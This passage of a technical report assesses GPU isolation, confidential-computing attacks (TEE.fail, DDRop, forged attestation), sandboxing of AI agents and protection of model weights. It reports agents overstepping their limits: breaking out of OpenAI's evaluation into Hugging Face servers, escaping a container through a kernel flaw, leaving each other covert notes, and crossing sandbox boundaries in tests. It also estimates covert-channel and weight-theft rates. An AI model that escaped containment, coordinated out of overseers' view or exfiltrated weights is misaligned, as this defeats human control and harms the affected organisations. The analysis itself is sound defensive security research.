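| Language model on four GPUs, tuned software | About 1.5% |
| Language model on eight GPUs, tuned software | About 3% |
| Language model on one GPU, software as shipped | About 35–39% |
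| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Confidential computing doesn't slow the arithmetic. Most of the slowdown comes from communication, and launching a GPU program takes about 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.5 because the command has to go through an encrypted channel. In a synthetic test with about 181 launches per step, confidential computing made each step 2.4 times as long. Bundling the launches so that the host could submit them all at once cut the slowdown to about 4%. Training slows down more because the GPUs constantly exchange results over NVLink, and bundling doesn't reduce that traffic.

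Copies from the host run at about 10 GB per second for each GPU, so loading 140 GB of weights onto one B200 would take at least 14 seconds. That delay hardly matters for a model that stays loaded for days, but it would matter for a service that keeps swapping models. Earlier work on Hopper found the same weak point. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites one study that identified transfers between processor and GPU as an important source of overhead, and another that found that swapping models took longer.

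Two Confidential.ai employees wrote the Blackwell study, and the company presumably benefits if the technology appears to have low overhead. The comparison is careful, though, and includes the bad results alongside the good ones. An operator who turns the feature on without tuning should expect overhead closer to 35–39%.

### An outside look at the H100

NVIDIA has published little about the internals of its system, and most of the code is closed. Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed them by recording what the driver sends to an H100. They then checked six routes data takes between the confidential virtual machine and the GPU.

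The system encrypted the contents of commands but left much of the information about them readable. An operator could see when the driver sent commands and sometimes infer which kind. By altering this unprotected information, the operator might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. The team also timed 4,394 memory transfers and found that those of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so a transfer's duration gives a clue to its size.

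Researchers found a similar gap in memory clearing. The commands that erase freed GPU memory are signed, so the operator can't change them, but the signal that the erasure has finished is unprotected.

None of these findings exposed weights or prompts. However, weights and prompts travel mostly through CUDA, whose main parts are closed source, and the researchers marked that route as unknown. The findings are good evidence that the system encrypts most of what it should on the routes the researchers could inspect, but they don't show whether it protects the CUDA route, which matters most to a model's owner. The researchers reported everything to NVIDIA before publishing.

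The tests covered one whole GPU, so they don't show whether confidential computing holds up on a MIG instance. There is reason to doubt that it does, because *Behind Bars* found timing signals between instances on the same chip. Confidential computing restricts some of the GPU's timing functions to prevent such leaks, but Asad and Grunseid could still take their measurements with one of the GPU's other clocks.

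### Physical attacks: TEE.fail and DDRop

An attack on the main processor's protection can also defeat the GPU's, because the GPU trusts whoever controls the confidential virtual machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the firm van Schaik disclosed one such attack, called TEE.fail.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) placed a small circuit board between the processor and a module of DDR5, the memory in current servers, and recorded the encrypted traffic. Their equipment was mostly second-hand and cost under $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They also needed control of the server's operating system.

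The encryption is weak because it is deterministic, meaning that the same data in the same place always produces the same scrambled result. An observer who sees a scrambled value twice knows that the data repeated. The team used such repetitions to recover a key that an Intel server uses to prove it is genuine, although Intel's checks rated the server as fully up to date. They could then sign reports for machines with no protection.

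Researchers defeated GPU attestation without attacking a GPU by pairing a forged Intel report with a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer. Two applications built on dstack, a toolkit for running containers in confidential virtual machines, accepted the pair even though the work ran unprotected. A customer would have seen both checks pass and sent their data to a machine whose operator could read it.

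*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a board that can tamper with memory as well as listen to it. The board makes the memory discard chosen writes without the processor detecting the loss, so old data stays in place. The processor's encryption can't reveal this because the old data still decrypts correctly. The parts cost $159, and an attacker who already controls the host's software needs one brief visit to install the board.

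On Intel TDX, the team used dropped writes to read another virtual machine's memory and to give a malicious virtual machine the identity of a trusted one. TDX's optional stronger mode blocks the memory reads but not the identity forgery. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), earlier boards that interfered with memory worked only on the older DDR4.

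AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP and that AMD plans no mitigation for TEE.fail. Intel (2025) also maintained its earlier position that such attacks are out of scope, and told the TEE.fail team that no update can change the memory encryption in current processors.

This position is consistent with what the companies had published before, and stronger encryption for a terabyte of memory is hard to build. But confidential computing is sold on the promise that customers needn't trust the operator, who has physical access to the servers. In practice, the technology protects against the operator's software and remote staff much better than against a technician at the server.

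### Attacks by the host's software alone

That exclusion doesn't cover other attacks from 2026, because they need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on SEV-SNP in which a malicious host redirects memory traffic while AMD's security processor is starting. The start-up checks pass, but important memory protections are never put in place. The host can then read and change the virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation.

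*SKYFALL* also attacks from privileged software on the host, recovering pieces of a confidential virtual machine's data that remain in the processor's cache. AMD assigned the flaw CVE-2026-40671. Mior is the more damaging of the two, since The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) attributes the ability to change memory and forge reports only to Mior. Both matter to GPU customers because SEV-SNP is one of the two systems that NVIDIA's protection depends on. The IBM and Ohio State team ran its H100 on an SEV-SNP server.

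Intel's processors have also faced software attacks. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to a study in which a malicious host inferred a virtual machine's data by monitoring the virtual machine's use of shared caches. Intel says software inside the virtual machine can prevent this by following its guidance on side channels. That makes the developers of the customer's software responsible for the protection, and a customer who installs a standard AI framework cannot easily check whether they followed the guidance.

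Even when nobody has stolen a key, attestation can also fail because a customer's program can check a genuine server and then unknowingly send encrypted data to a different one. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The problem affects real products, including the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

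Attestation establishes which software is running, but not where the machine is or who has physical access to it. According to Chuang and colleagues, some services have therefore begun, since TEE.fail, to check that a server is in a known data centre or to accept only processors on an approved list. Customers who rely on these checks are again trusting the data centre's owner, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary.

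### The protections side by side

The table adds the protections from earlier sections.

| Protection | Failure it addresses | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Whole GPU in a virtual machine | A driver or Toolkit flaw that would give control of the host | Flaws in the hypervisor or GPU firmware, signals through shared links, and spying by the operator |
| gVisor's nvproxy | Flaws in driver requests that it doesn't forward | Flaws in requests that it does forward, and attacks by GPU programs |
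| Encrypted transfer to the GPU | The operator reading or altering data on the way | Clues from timing, sizes and unencrypted control information |
| Protected region of GPU memory | The host reading weights and prompts on the GPU | Plaintext for anyone who gets past the firewall |
| Attestation | Sending data to fake hardware or altered software | Forged reports, and diversion to another machine |
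| Clearing memory between users | Reading leftover data | Any kind of memory that the wipe misses |
| MIG | Reading or changing a neighbour's memory | Timing signals through parts that the instances share |
| ECC | Most Rowhammer bit flips | Crashes, and rare errors that it doesn't detect |
| IOMMU | The GPU accessing host memory outside its allotment | A driver that trusts false data from the GPU |

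## What the findings mean for sandboxing AI agents

An AI agent usually runs in two places. The model runs on GPU servers, often in the data centre of the company that provides it. The code it writes runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment that may be on a different machine. The model sends a command as text, and the sandbox runs it and sends back the output as text. Most sandboxes have no GPU because tasks like editing files and browsing the web don't need one. Code in those sandboxes can't send instructions to the GPUs that run the model.

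Agents that do AI research are the main exception. An agent that trains a small model or measures the speed of a GPU program needs a GPU inside its sandbox. How the operator provides that GPU determines which of the disclosed weaknesses apply.

### No GPU in the sandbox

Without the GPU's device files, code in the sandbox can't send requests to the GPU driver or run GPU programs. It therefore can't read leftover GPU memory, time a neighbour's GPU work or hammer GPU memory. It also can't reach the 98 display-driver flaws in NVIDIA's September 2026 bulletin. If the host has GPUs, NVIDIA's Container Toolkit may still run when the container starts, because it can become Docker's default way of starting containers. Machines with no NVIDIA software don't have this problem.

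A neighbour with a GPU might still learn something about the agent. In the *PAGE404* tests, a spy with part of a GH200 could often identify programs that ran only on the server's CPU.

The agent also stays away from GPUs only as long as the sandbox's other protections work. If it steals cluster-wide administrator credentials, it can usually start programs on any machine in the cluster, including those with GPUs.

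### A GPU shared through containers

A host is most exposed when an agent's code can send requests to the host's GPU driver. On an unpatched host, an agent could try to exploit CVE-2026-65152, a permission flaw from December 2026. gVisor's nvproxy blocks many driver requests but can't inspect GPU programs.

Flaws in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit also matter for sandboxing agents. BeyondMachines called one of them, NVIDIAScape, trivial to exploit, but the exploit requires a malicious container image. An agent that can only run commands in a container its operator built has much less opportunity to exploit it than one that can build images or submit its own jobs.

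How much the memory weaknesses matter depends on who else is using the GPU. If an agent has a server to itself and works only on public data, leftover memory contains nothing worth stealing. When another container on the same GPU is answering customers' questions, the agent might recover their prompts if the GPU leaks leftover data, or corrupt the model's weights if the GPU is vulnerable to Rowhammer. MIG separates the containers' memory, but they still share the host driver.

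### A whole GPU in a virtual machine

Here an agent that exploits the driver or the Toolkit gains control of the guest only, and GPUBreach should stop there too.

An agent with root access to a guest virtual machine can still switch off monitoring software running there, edit logs stored there and read any credentials the operator left behind. Monitoring and network limits therefore belong outside the guest.

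| Weakness | No GPU | GPU shared through containers | Whole GPU in a virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover GPU data | Doesn't apply | Other containers' data, on chips that leak | A previous user's data, if nobody cleared the card |
| Timing signals | The agent can't measure them on a GPU | Apply, even with MIG | Mainly through links between GPUs |
| GPU Rowhammer | Doesn't apply | Applies to some workstation cards | Should affect only the guest |
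| GPU driver flaws | Don't apply | Can give control of the host | Give control of the guest |
| Container Toolkit flaws | Don't apply if the host lacks the Toolkit | Can give control of the host | Give control of the guest |

Giving each agent its own GPU is expensive because the GPU may sit idle for hours while the agent writes code, then run that code for only minutes. An operator could instead keep the agent in a sandbox without a GPU and send its training jobs to a separate virtual machine that has a GPU but no internet access. The jobs would still contain untrusted code, but many agents could take turns on the same GPU if the operator reset the virtual machine and the card between jobs.

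### How capable agents are

The disclosed GPU attacks took specialists a lot of work, but that offers little reassurance because recent tests suggest that the best AI agents can do much of this kind of work.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps. The designers of earlier AISI networks had deliberately left a weak path for the models to find, but this one had none. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

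Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its test networks before.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. An agent in a company's sandbox would normally face more resistance, but an operator can't count on it giving up, since these models kept working productively for many hours.

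*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from the security company Irregular, reports a less one-sided result from trials in which the model had to find previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges that Irregular rated Hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any rated Elite, the top category. GPT-6 Astra solved a smaller share of the Medium challenges (30%) than of the Hard ones, so the ratings may not match what is difficult for a model.

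Nobody has published a test of whether an AI model can find new flaws in NVIDIA's Linux driver. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's own tests, in which GPT-6 Astra found new, exploitable flaws in browser and operating-system targets by itself, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. A model that can find new flaws in an operating system could probably find some in NVIDIA's driver too, because the driver contains similar kinds of mistakes and is partly open source.

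### Whether agents try to get out

Ability matters less if agents stay where their operators put them. Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos 5.2 does. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Mythos as the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, which has stronger safeguards against misuse. Organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

The tests used a deliberately weakened sandbox, so they measured whether a model would cross the boundary when it could. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The figure was 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports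 the improvement.

That is a large drop, but even a low rate makes a crossing likely over enough runs. If each run independently had a 3.1% chance of a crossing, the chance of at least one in 100 runs would be 1 − 0.969¹⁰⁰, or about 96%. Ordinary runs are probably safer than scenarios designed to provoke a crossing, so the real figure should be lower. Still, a company that runs thousands of agents needs a sandbox that can contain one that misbehaves.

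The model may also have behaved better because it suspected it was being tested. In a separate set of behavioural audits, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice in 43% of transcripts. LessWrong user cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, the 3.1% is hard to apply to real use.

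Newer models don't always behave better. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than previous OpenAI models.

### How agents have reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal security evaluation and into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to solve hacking exercises, but some looked for the answers online instead. OpenAI had blocked direct internet access but let the agents install software through a shared package server. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in that server to get online. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident.

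They then found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet. They used these and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its servers and download four private code repositories.

Two agents had also broken out of their sandbox and gained root access to the virtual machine around it. When one of them tried to reach the internet from there, OpenAI's network controls stopped it, but it then got around them through the package server, which OpenAI had deliberately made available. OpenAI describes no escape from a virtual machine to the physical server.

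On 19 July, agents adapted public attack code for a recently disclosed Linux kernel flaw and used it to escape a container and take over the host machine. This is a warning for operators who delay GPU driver updates, since an agent may not need to discover a driver flaw if a known one is still unpatched.

The agents in the other public cases needed less skill. In AISI's own July incident, the internet connection was intentional. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, including an attempt to put malicious code into a real open-source project. Of the 43 runs that used Mythos 5, nine (about one in five) included unauthorised actions. The agents ran in virtual machines and none tried to break out, presumably because they already had the access they needed.

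Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases, in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An outside partner had built the tests, and the models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online. Anthropic missed the fourth case in its first search. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. OpenAI has also disclosed that its models reached the internet during a test by Irregular that was meant to be offline. Meta has said that its models hacked real systems during testing too, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

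No public account of these cases describes an agent escaping through a GPU, its driver or NVIDIA's Container Toolkit. NHN Cloud said its breach involved a GPU driver, but nobody has identified the attacker or linked the breach to an AI agent.

### Flaws in NVIDIA's own agent sandbox

Sandbox software can also have security flaws of its own. NVIDIA makes OpenShell, a sandbox for AI agents, and NemoClaw, which can run agents built with OpenClaw inside OpenShell. On 25 August 2026, NVIDIA disclosed 18 flaws in the two products, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026). Two of the OpenShell flaws scored 9.9 out of 10 for severity.

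One of these, CVE-2026-65093, affected versions up to 0.0.33 and let an attacker escape the sandbox. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026) classifies it as an uncontrolled search path, meaning the program looked for files it needed in places an attacker could influence. The other, described in CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65083* (2026), was in the interface that sets up new sandboxes, where OpenShell's list of inputs to reject was incomplete.

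Both OpenShell flaws score higher than the driver flaw, CVE-2026-65152, which scored 8.8. All three can do the maximum harm and cross a security boundary, but NVIDIA rated the OpenShell flaws as exploitable over a network, while an attacker has to run code on the machine to use the driver flaw.

A third flaw let an attacker bypass OpenShell's rules on network requests. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65092* (2026) gives it a score of 8.5. An operator might use such rules to give an agent read-only access to a service, so a bypass can matter even if the agent never leaves its sandbox.

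NemoClaw's flaws show how an attacker can use an agent without controlling it from the start. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-24222* reports that, in an earlier case, text planted where the agent would read it could make the agent send out the host's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys. NVIDIA hadn't properly kept these variables out of the sandbox.

Another NemoClaw flaw, CVE-2026-65105, could let a malicious web page alter the model itself. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* describes how the page could reach the program serving the model when NemoClaw ran it on the same machine as the agent. The attacker did not have to break through the sandbox, because the model ran outside it.

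None of these mistakes is a failure of GPU memory isolation. As described, they involve file locations, rejected inputs, network rules and access to a local service, and they could occur on a machine with no GPU. They do show that running the agent and its model on one machine removes a useful separation, since an agent that escapes to the host may then reach the model's weights and GPU.

### How much GPU access matters

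GPU access is probably an under-examined weakness in containment. It gives an agent access to a large driver with a long record of flaws. OpenAI's plan after the Hugging Face incident covers virtual machines, networks, supporting services and monitoring, but doesn't mention GPUs. The agents most likely to need GPUs are those doing AI research, often inside companies with valuable models to protect.

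The argument for worrying about other routes first is that agents have already got out through them, using open networks, exposed credentials, misconfigured tests and flaws in ordinary software. These weaknesses are common even in careful organisations. AISI, for example, spent two weeks using models to search a staging copy of its own research platform and found several real misconfigurations.

However, the incidents provide little evidence about sandboxes that have a GPU. No agent escaped through a GPU, but the published accounts don't mention any in the agents' sandboxes, and if there were none, such an escape was impossible. Estimating the risk for AI research agents would require counting escapes among agents that did have GPUs, and no such count is public.

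Agents also tend to use the first method that works. OpenAI found that they were more likely to join the break-out when their task was hard. The evaluation had 898 exercises, including 198 that no model had solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed with each other during the incident. An agent with an impossible task and a well-configured network would have more reason to try to break out through the driver.

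The agents left each other notes on the package server, and after OpenAI rebuilt it, they found another way to leave notes there. A GPU covert channel could also carry such notes. The slowest MIG channel that researchers have measured would take about a second to send 200 characters. No agent has been caught using a GPU covert channel, and a shared file is much easier to use. But an operator who must keep two agents from communicating, for example because one checks the other's work, should give them separate GPUs on separate servers.

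Credentials and network access deserve nearly all of the attention when an agent has no GPU. If the agent runs in a container with a GPU, the driver and the Toolkit are among the highest priorities, along with the host's kernel. An agent has already escaped a container through a known kernel flaw, and a driver flaw can give an agent the same control of the host. Rowhammer and timing attacks are lower priorities because they need particular hardware or reveal little, and an agent that controls the host has no use for them.

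Running agents that use GPUs inside virtual machines addresses flaws in both the driver and the Toolkit, including undiscovered ones. OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted model code, with separate network controls at the sandbox and across the cluster. It adopted these measures because of an incident with no known GPU involvement, but the same design would limit the damage from a GPU driver flaw if the driver runs inside the virtual machine.

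## What the findings mean for protecting model weights

A company can encrypt a model's weights on disk and in transit, but in practice a GPU needs them decrypted to compute with them. While the model runs, the secrecy of the weights depends on how well the GPU's memory is isolated from other tenants, the host and anyone who can physically open the server.

### Copying, inferring and corrupting

Copying a model's weights does the most lasting damage, because the owner can't take the copy back. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research institute RAND, estimated that running a frontier model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief would avoid nearly all the expense of creating the model and could use it without the owner's restrictions or monitoring. Rowhammer attacks such as GPUBreach make copying possible on a vulnerable GPU.

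Inferring facts about a model is much less harmful than stealing its weights. A spy using timing attacks on MIG can recognise only models they have recorded beforehand, so they couldn't identify an unreleased model, which only its owner can run.

Corrupting a model can make its answers wrong without exposing its weights. RAND deliberately excluded corruption and considered only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. The later *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is meant to protect the integrity and availability of models as well as their secrecy. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) counts deliberate, malicious modification of a model's weights as a critical safety incident, alongside theft.

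A rule meant to keep models trustworthy should cover the code that computes with the weights as well as the weights themselves. GPUBreach ruined five models by changing one instruction in an NVIDIA library, without altering any weights.

### How long a theft would take

A program that can already read the weights could send them out of a MIG partition through a covert channel. The fastest single channel that Nazaraliyev and colleagues built carried 8,500 bits per second. At that rate, sending one terabyte (8 trillion bits) would take about 30 years.

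| What the attacker sends | Size | Time at 8,500 bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| An encryption key | 256 bits | 0.03 seconds |
| A page of text | 3,000 characters | 3 seconds |
| One gigabyte | 1 GB | 11 days |
| 70 billion weights at 4 bits each | 35 GB | 1 year |
| 70 billion weights at 16 bits each | 140 GB | 4 years |
| One terabyte | 1 TB | 30 years |

These times ignore errors and interruptions, so a real transfer would take longer. But a thief may not need the whole file. RAND advises owners to assume that 4 bits per weight are enough for decent performance. It adds that in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token, a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. To be safe, it suggests treating a model as at least ten times smaller than it is. By that rule, stealing a 1 TB model would still take about three years.

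An attacker could also use several channels at once. With a sender and a receiver on each of 100 GPUs, transferring 1 TB would take less than four months, but the attacker would have to keep a much larger operation hidden the whole time.

Slow channels are a far greater threat to keys than to the weights themselves. A thief who has copied an encrypted file of weights from a badly protected disk can't use it without the key, which a program inside the partition could leak almost instantly. Research ideas are also small enough to steal this way. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that people can give away some valuable techniques in a brief conversation, and a written summary of one might take only seconds to send.

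The 30-year figure depends on the hardware. The covert channel that Dutta and colleagues built between two linked P100 GPUs could send 1 TB in about three days.

An attacker who controls the host or the GPU's page tables can read the weights directly and send them over the server's network connection, without a covert channel. At 10 gigabits per second, sending 1 TB takes about 13 minutes. For the owner of a large model, a driver flaw or an escape through NVIDIA's Container Toolkit is therefore much more dangerous than a timing leak.

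### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies, and used their views to define five security levels. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic encryption and access controls; ordinary cloud data centres are acceptable |
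| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights stored only on servers, with strong encryption |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | No machines shared with other organisations or less secure programs |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on output, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation, or special tamper-proof devices that never release the weights |

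The SL3 rule against sharing machines with other customers would prevent many of the attacks that researchers have demonstrated on GPUs, because no other customer would be on the machine to read a company's leftover data, time its work or hammer its memory. Attackers can still break into the company's own account. A company that rents an eighth of a GPU, or one MIG instance, can't meet SL3 however well the partition works.

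SL4 is harder to reach in a cloud. RAND suspected that standard cloud services couldn't provide the separation SL4 requires, though a more specialised service might. SL4 also requires an audit of the source code of all hardware on the devices concerned, and RAND named GPUs as a particularly large gap. Outsiders still can't fully audit GPU code, because much of the code behind NVIDIA's confidential computing is closed source.

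The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next strategic step, although RAND judged in mid-2024 that it wasn't ready for production use on GPUs. RAND also specified that the protected environment must resist physical attacks, hold the only copy of the key that decrypts the weights, and run only audited code that can output nothing but the model's answers.

NVIDIA's confidential computing has since become fast enough for practical use, but it doesn't meet the first condition because NVIDIA's threat model excludes physical attacks. A company can't reach SL4 just by switching on confidential computing. It would also need to control what its own code can output, which attestation doesn't check.

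RAND presents these lists as rough benchmarks, not a formal standard. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states.

### Who shares hardware with the weights

When a laboratory trains and runs models on its own clusters, the programs sharing its GPUs belong to its employees or its own AI agents. An employee who can read the weights directly does not need a GPU attack to obtain them, so at SL3 RAND would prevent most authorised staff from reading them directly. These staff would use software that accepts text and returns only the model's output. At most 50 people could work with the weights freely, on an isolated network, and only 20 could make copies.

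Restrictions like these slow research. RAND notes that popular tools for debugging models and studying their internals would break the rules because they give full access to the weights.

The experiments that AI agents run need a similar separation from model weights. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the most sensitive weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of a network that run only approved code, and running AI models' research experiments outside these enclaves. If an agent then escaped its sandbox through a GPU driver, it would reach other experiments but still have to break into an enclave to get the weights. The draft describes models that try to steal their own weights as a kind of insider threat, but it contains no measures designed specifically for that threat.

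A company that serves its model on rented GPUs also has to consider the risk from other tenants and the cloud provider's staff. Wiz's researchers reached customers' models on Paperspace after escaping a container, so small customers of shared services have reason to worry about other tenants. Renting whole servers keeps other tenants off the machine, but the provider's staff still have physical access.

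This problem affects the largest laboratories too. A forum post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that Anthropic's promise to resist corporate espionage teams must cover teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The TEE.fail and DDRop attacks showed that confidential computing only partly solves this problem.

### Limits on outbound data

Large models are slow to steal only if the attacker's connection is slow, so a company can delay theft by limiting how much data leaves the machines that hold its weights. The limit can work even after an attacker has taken over the host, provided that separate equipment enforces it.

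Anthropic introduced preliminary limits of this kind when it released Claude Opus 4. Its systems monitor outbound traffic for unusual activity and can block a suspected theft. The company expects to lower the limits until it would probably detect a thief before they finished stealing the weights, even if they had broken into much of its network. It says the work also helped it understand what data was leaving its systems.

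RAND suggests that at SL3, a server on which researchers can run any code they like might be limited to sending out 400 KB per hour. That is about 890 bits per second, not about 100 as RAND states. At that rate, a thief would get 3.5 GB in a year, or 0.35% of a 1 TB model.

RAND's other SL3 example is much looser. It would give each approved researcher 1 GB per month and allow perhaps 50 accounts. If attackers controlled all 50, they could take 600 GB in a year, more than half of a 1 TB model. A company using such quotas would also need to enforce RAND's overall limit of about 1% of the weights per year.

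SL4 uses hardware such as low-bandwidth cables to limit the data each connection can carry in a year to perhaps 5% of the size of the weights. For a 1 TB model, that is 50 GB a year, or about 1,600 bytes per second. If a token of English text is four bytes, the machines could send out only about 400 tokens per second. That may be enough for a small internal research team, but a popular chatbot produces far more text.

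Companies also have to add up the leaks from all their copies of a model. If 20 sites held the same model and each leaked a different 5% of it over a year, an attacker could assemble the whole model by the end of that year.

A GPU covert channel could bypass the limit on outbound data. Suppose the weights are in a MIG partition with a restricted network connection, and another tenant's partition has an unrestricted one. A malicious program in the first partition could pass data to the other tenant, who could then send it anywhere. At 8,500 bits per second, this would leak about 34 GB in a year, nearly ten times what RAND's limit of 400 KB per hour would allow. This is another reason to keep other tenants off the machine.

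The experts RAND consulted disagreed about these limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful and hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive. Both views can be right for different uses, since the limits suit a laboratory that mainly uses a model internally better than one that sells it to millions of people. The limits do nothing to stop an attacker from corrupting a model or stealing a short key.

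### Designing chips for the highest level

Thiergart and colleagues published their draft in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort to make RAND's highest security level achievable by 2028 or 2029. The draft assumes attackers as capable as 1,000 specialists working for years with up to $1 billion. It focuses on measures that take years to prepare, including changes to the chips.

One defense would make the GPU, or any other AI chip, enforce its own security. The chip would block the host from its sensitive memory, and even someone with full control of the host couldn't override this. Weights would arrive encrypted, and the chip would decrypt them only after blocking the host. It would also encrypt data sent to other chips over links such as NVLink.

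NVIDIA's Blackwell doesn't meet this standard. According to the draft, its memory isolation and code checks depend on the main processor's confidential computing. TEE.fail exploited this kind of dependence, so a chip that controlled its own protection would be less exposed to such an attack.

The draft would also restrict an enclave's chips to running code with an approved digital signature. This could block many of the known GPU attacks, which require the attacker to run a GPU program of their choice. But a compromised host might still run several approved operations in an order that leaks data, even though each is harmless alone. The draft suggests having the chip's firmware check the order, or combining the operations into larger programs that the company has tested as a whole.

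To reduce outbound data, the draft suggests removing a model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. The most capable model could also send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, which weaker models outside would carry out. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media, which could make training one model across several sites impractical.

The draft leaves open what the outbound limit should be and whether suitable chips will be available in time. Chip makers need years to add security features, so laboratories that want them by 2029 have to ask for them now.

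### What the laboratories have promised

Anthropic has published the most detail of the three laboratories considered here. Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections include more than 100 security controls, one of which requires two people to approve access to weights. The protections are mainly meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. In its 2024 plans for them, Anthropic (2026) also listed research tools that don't expose the weights directly, and fake weights that would reveal an intruder. In May 2025, it narrowed the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

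Anthropic's announcement of the controls doesn't mention GPUs or shared hosts. A separate white paper on Anthropic's website describes two designs for confidential computing on AI chips, one with protection built into the chip and one that extends the main processor's protection to the chip. The paper sets out design principles and doesn't commit the company to using either design.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", but only as a goal for the whole industry, because the company says it can't commit to these recommendations alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains Anthropic's reasoning that a company acting alone might fall behind less careful competitors.

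That is a real problem for a measure that slows research, but as a result Anthropic has no firm commitment to reach SL4. It has instead promised ambitious security research, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reports that the company had begun two such projects by April.

OpenAI has described its measures more generally. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said it had invested in protecting unreleased weights from insiders and had outlined the security of its research supercomputers. Its newer framework includes encrypting weights at rest and in transit and requiring approval by several people, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Neither form of encryption protects weights while a GPU is using them.

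METR, which evaluates AI models, compares 12 company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. It identifies measures against unauthorised access to weights as a common element. The companies broadly agree on this goal, but their agreement is little evidence of how Google DeepMind protects weights on shared hardware.

The laboratories and outside specialists also differ on how much security automated AI research will require. Anthropic's policy suggests roughly SL4, even though the company wants protection from attackers backed by the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues consider such research a primary reason to build SL5. RAND's definitions support the stricter view. SL4 is meant to stop most of those states' standard operations, but a model that could automate AI research would probably be a top priority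 for them.

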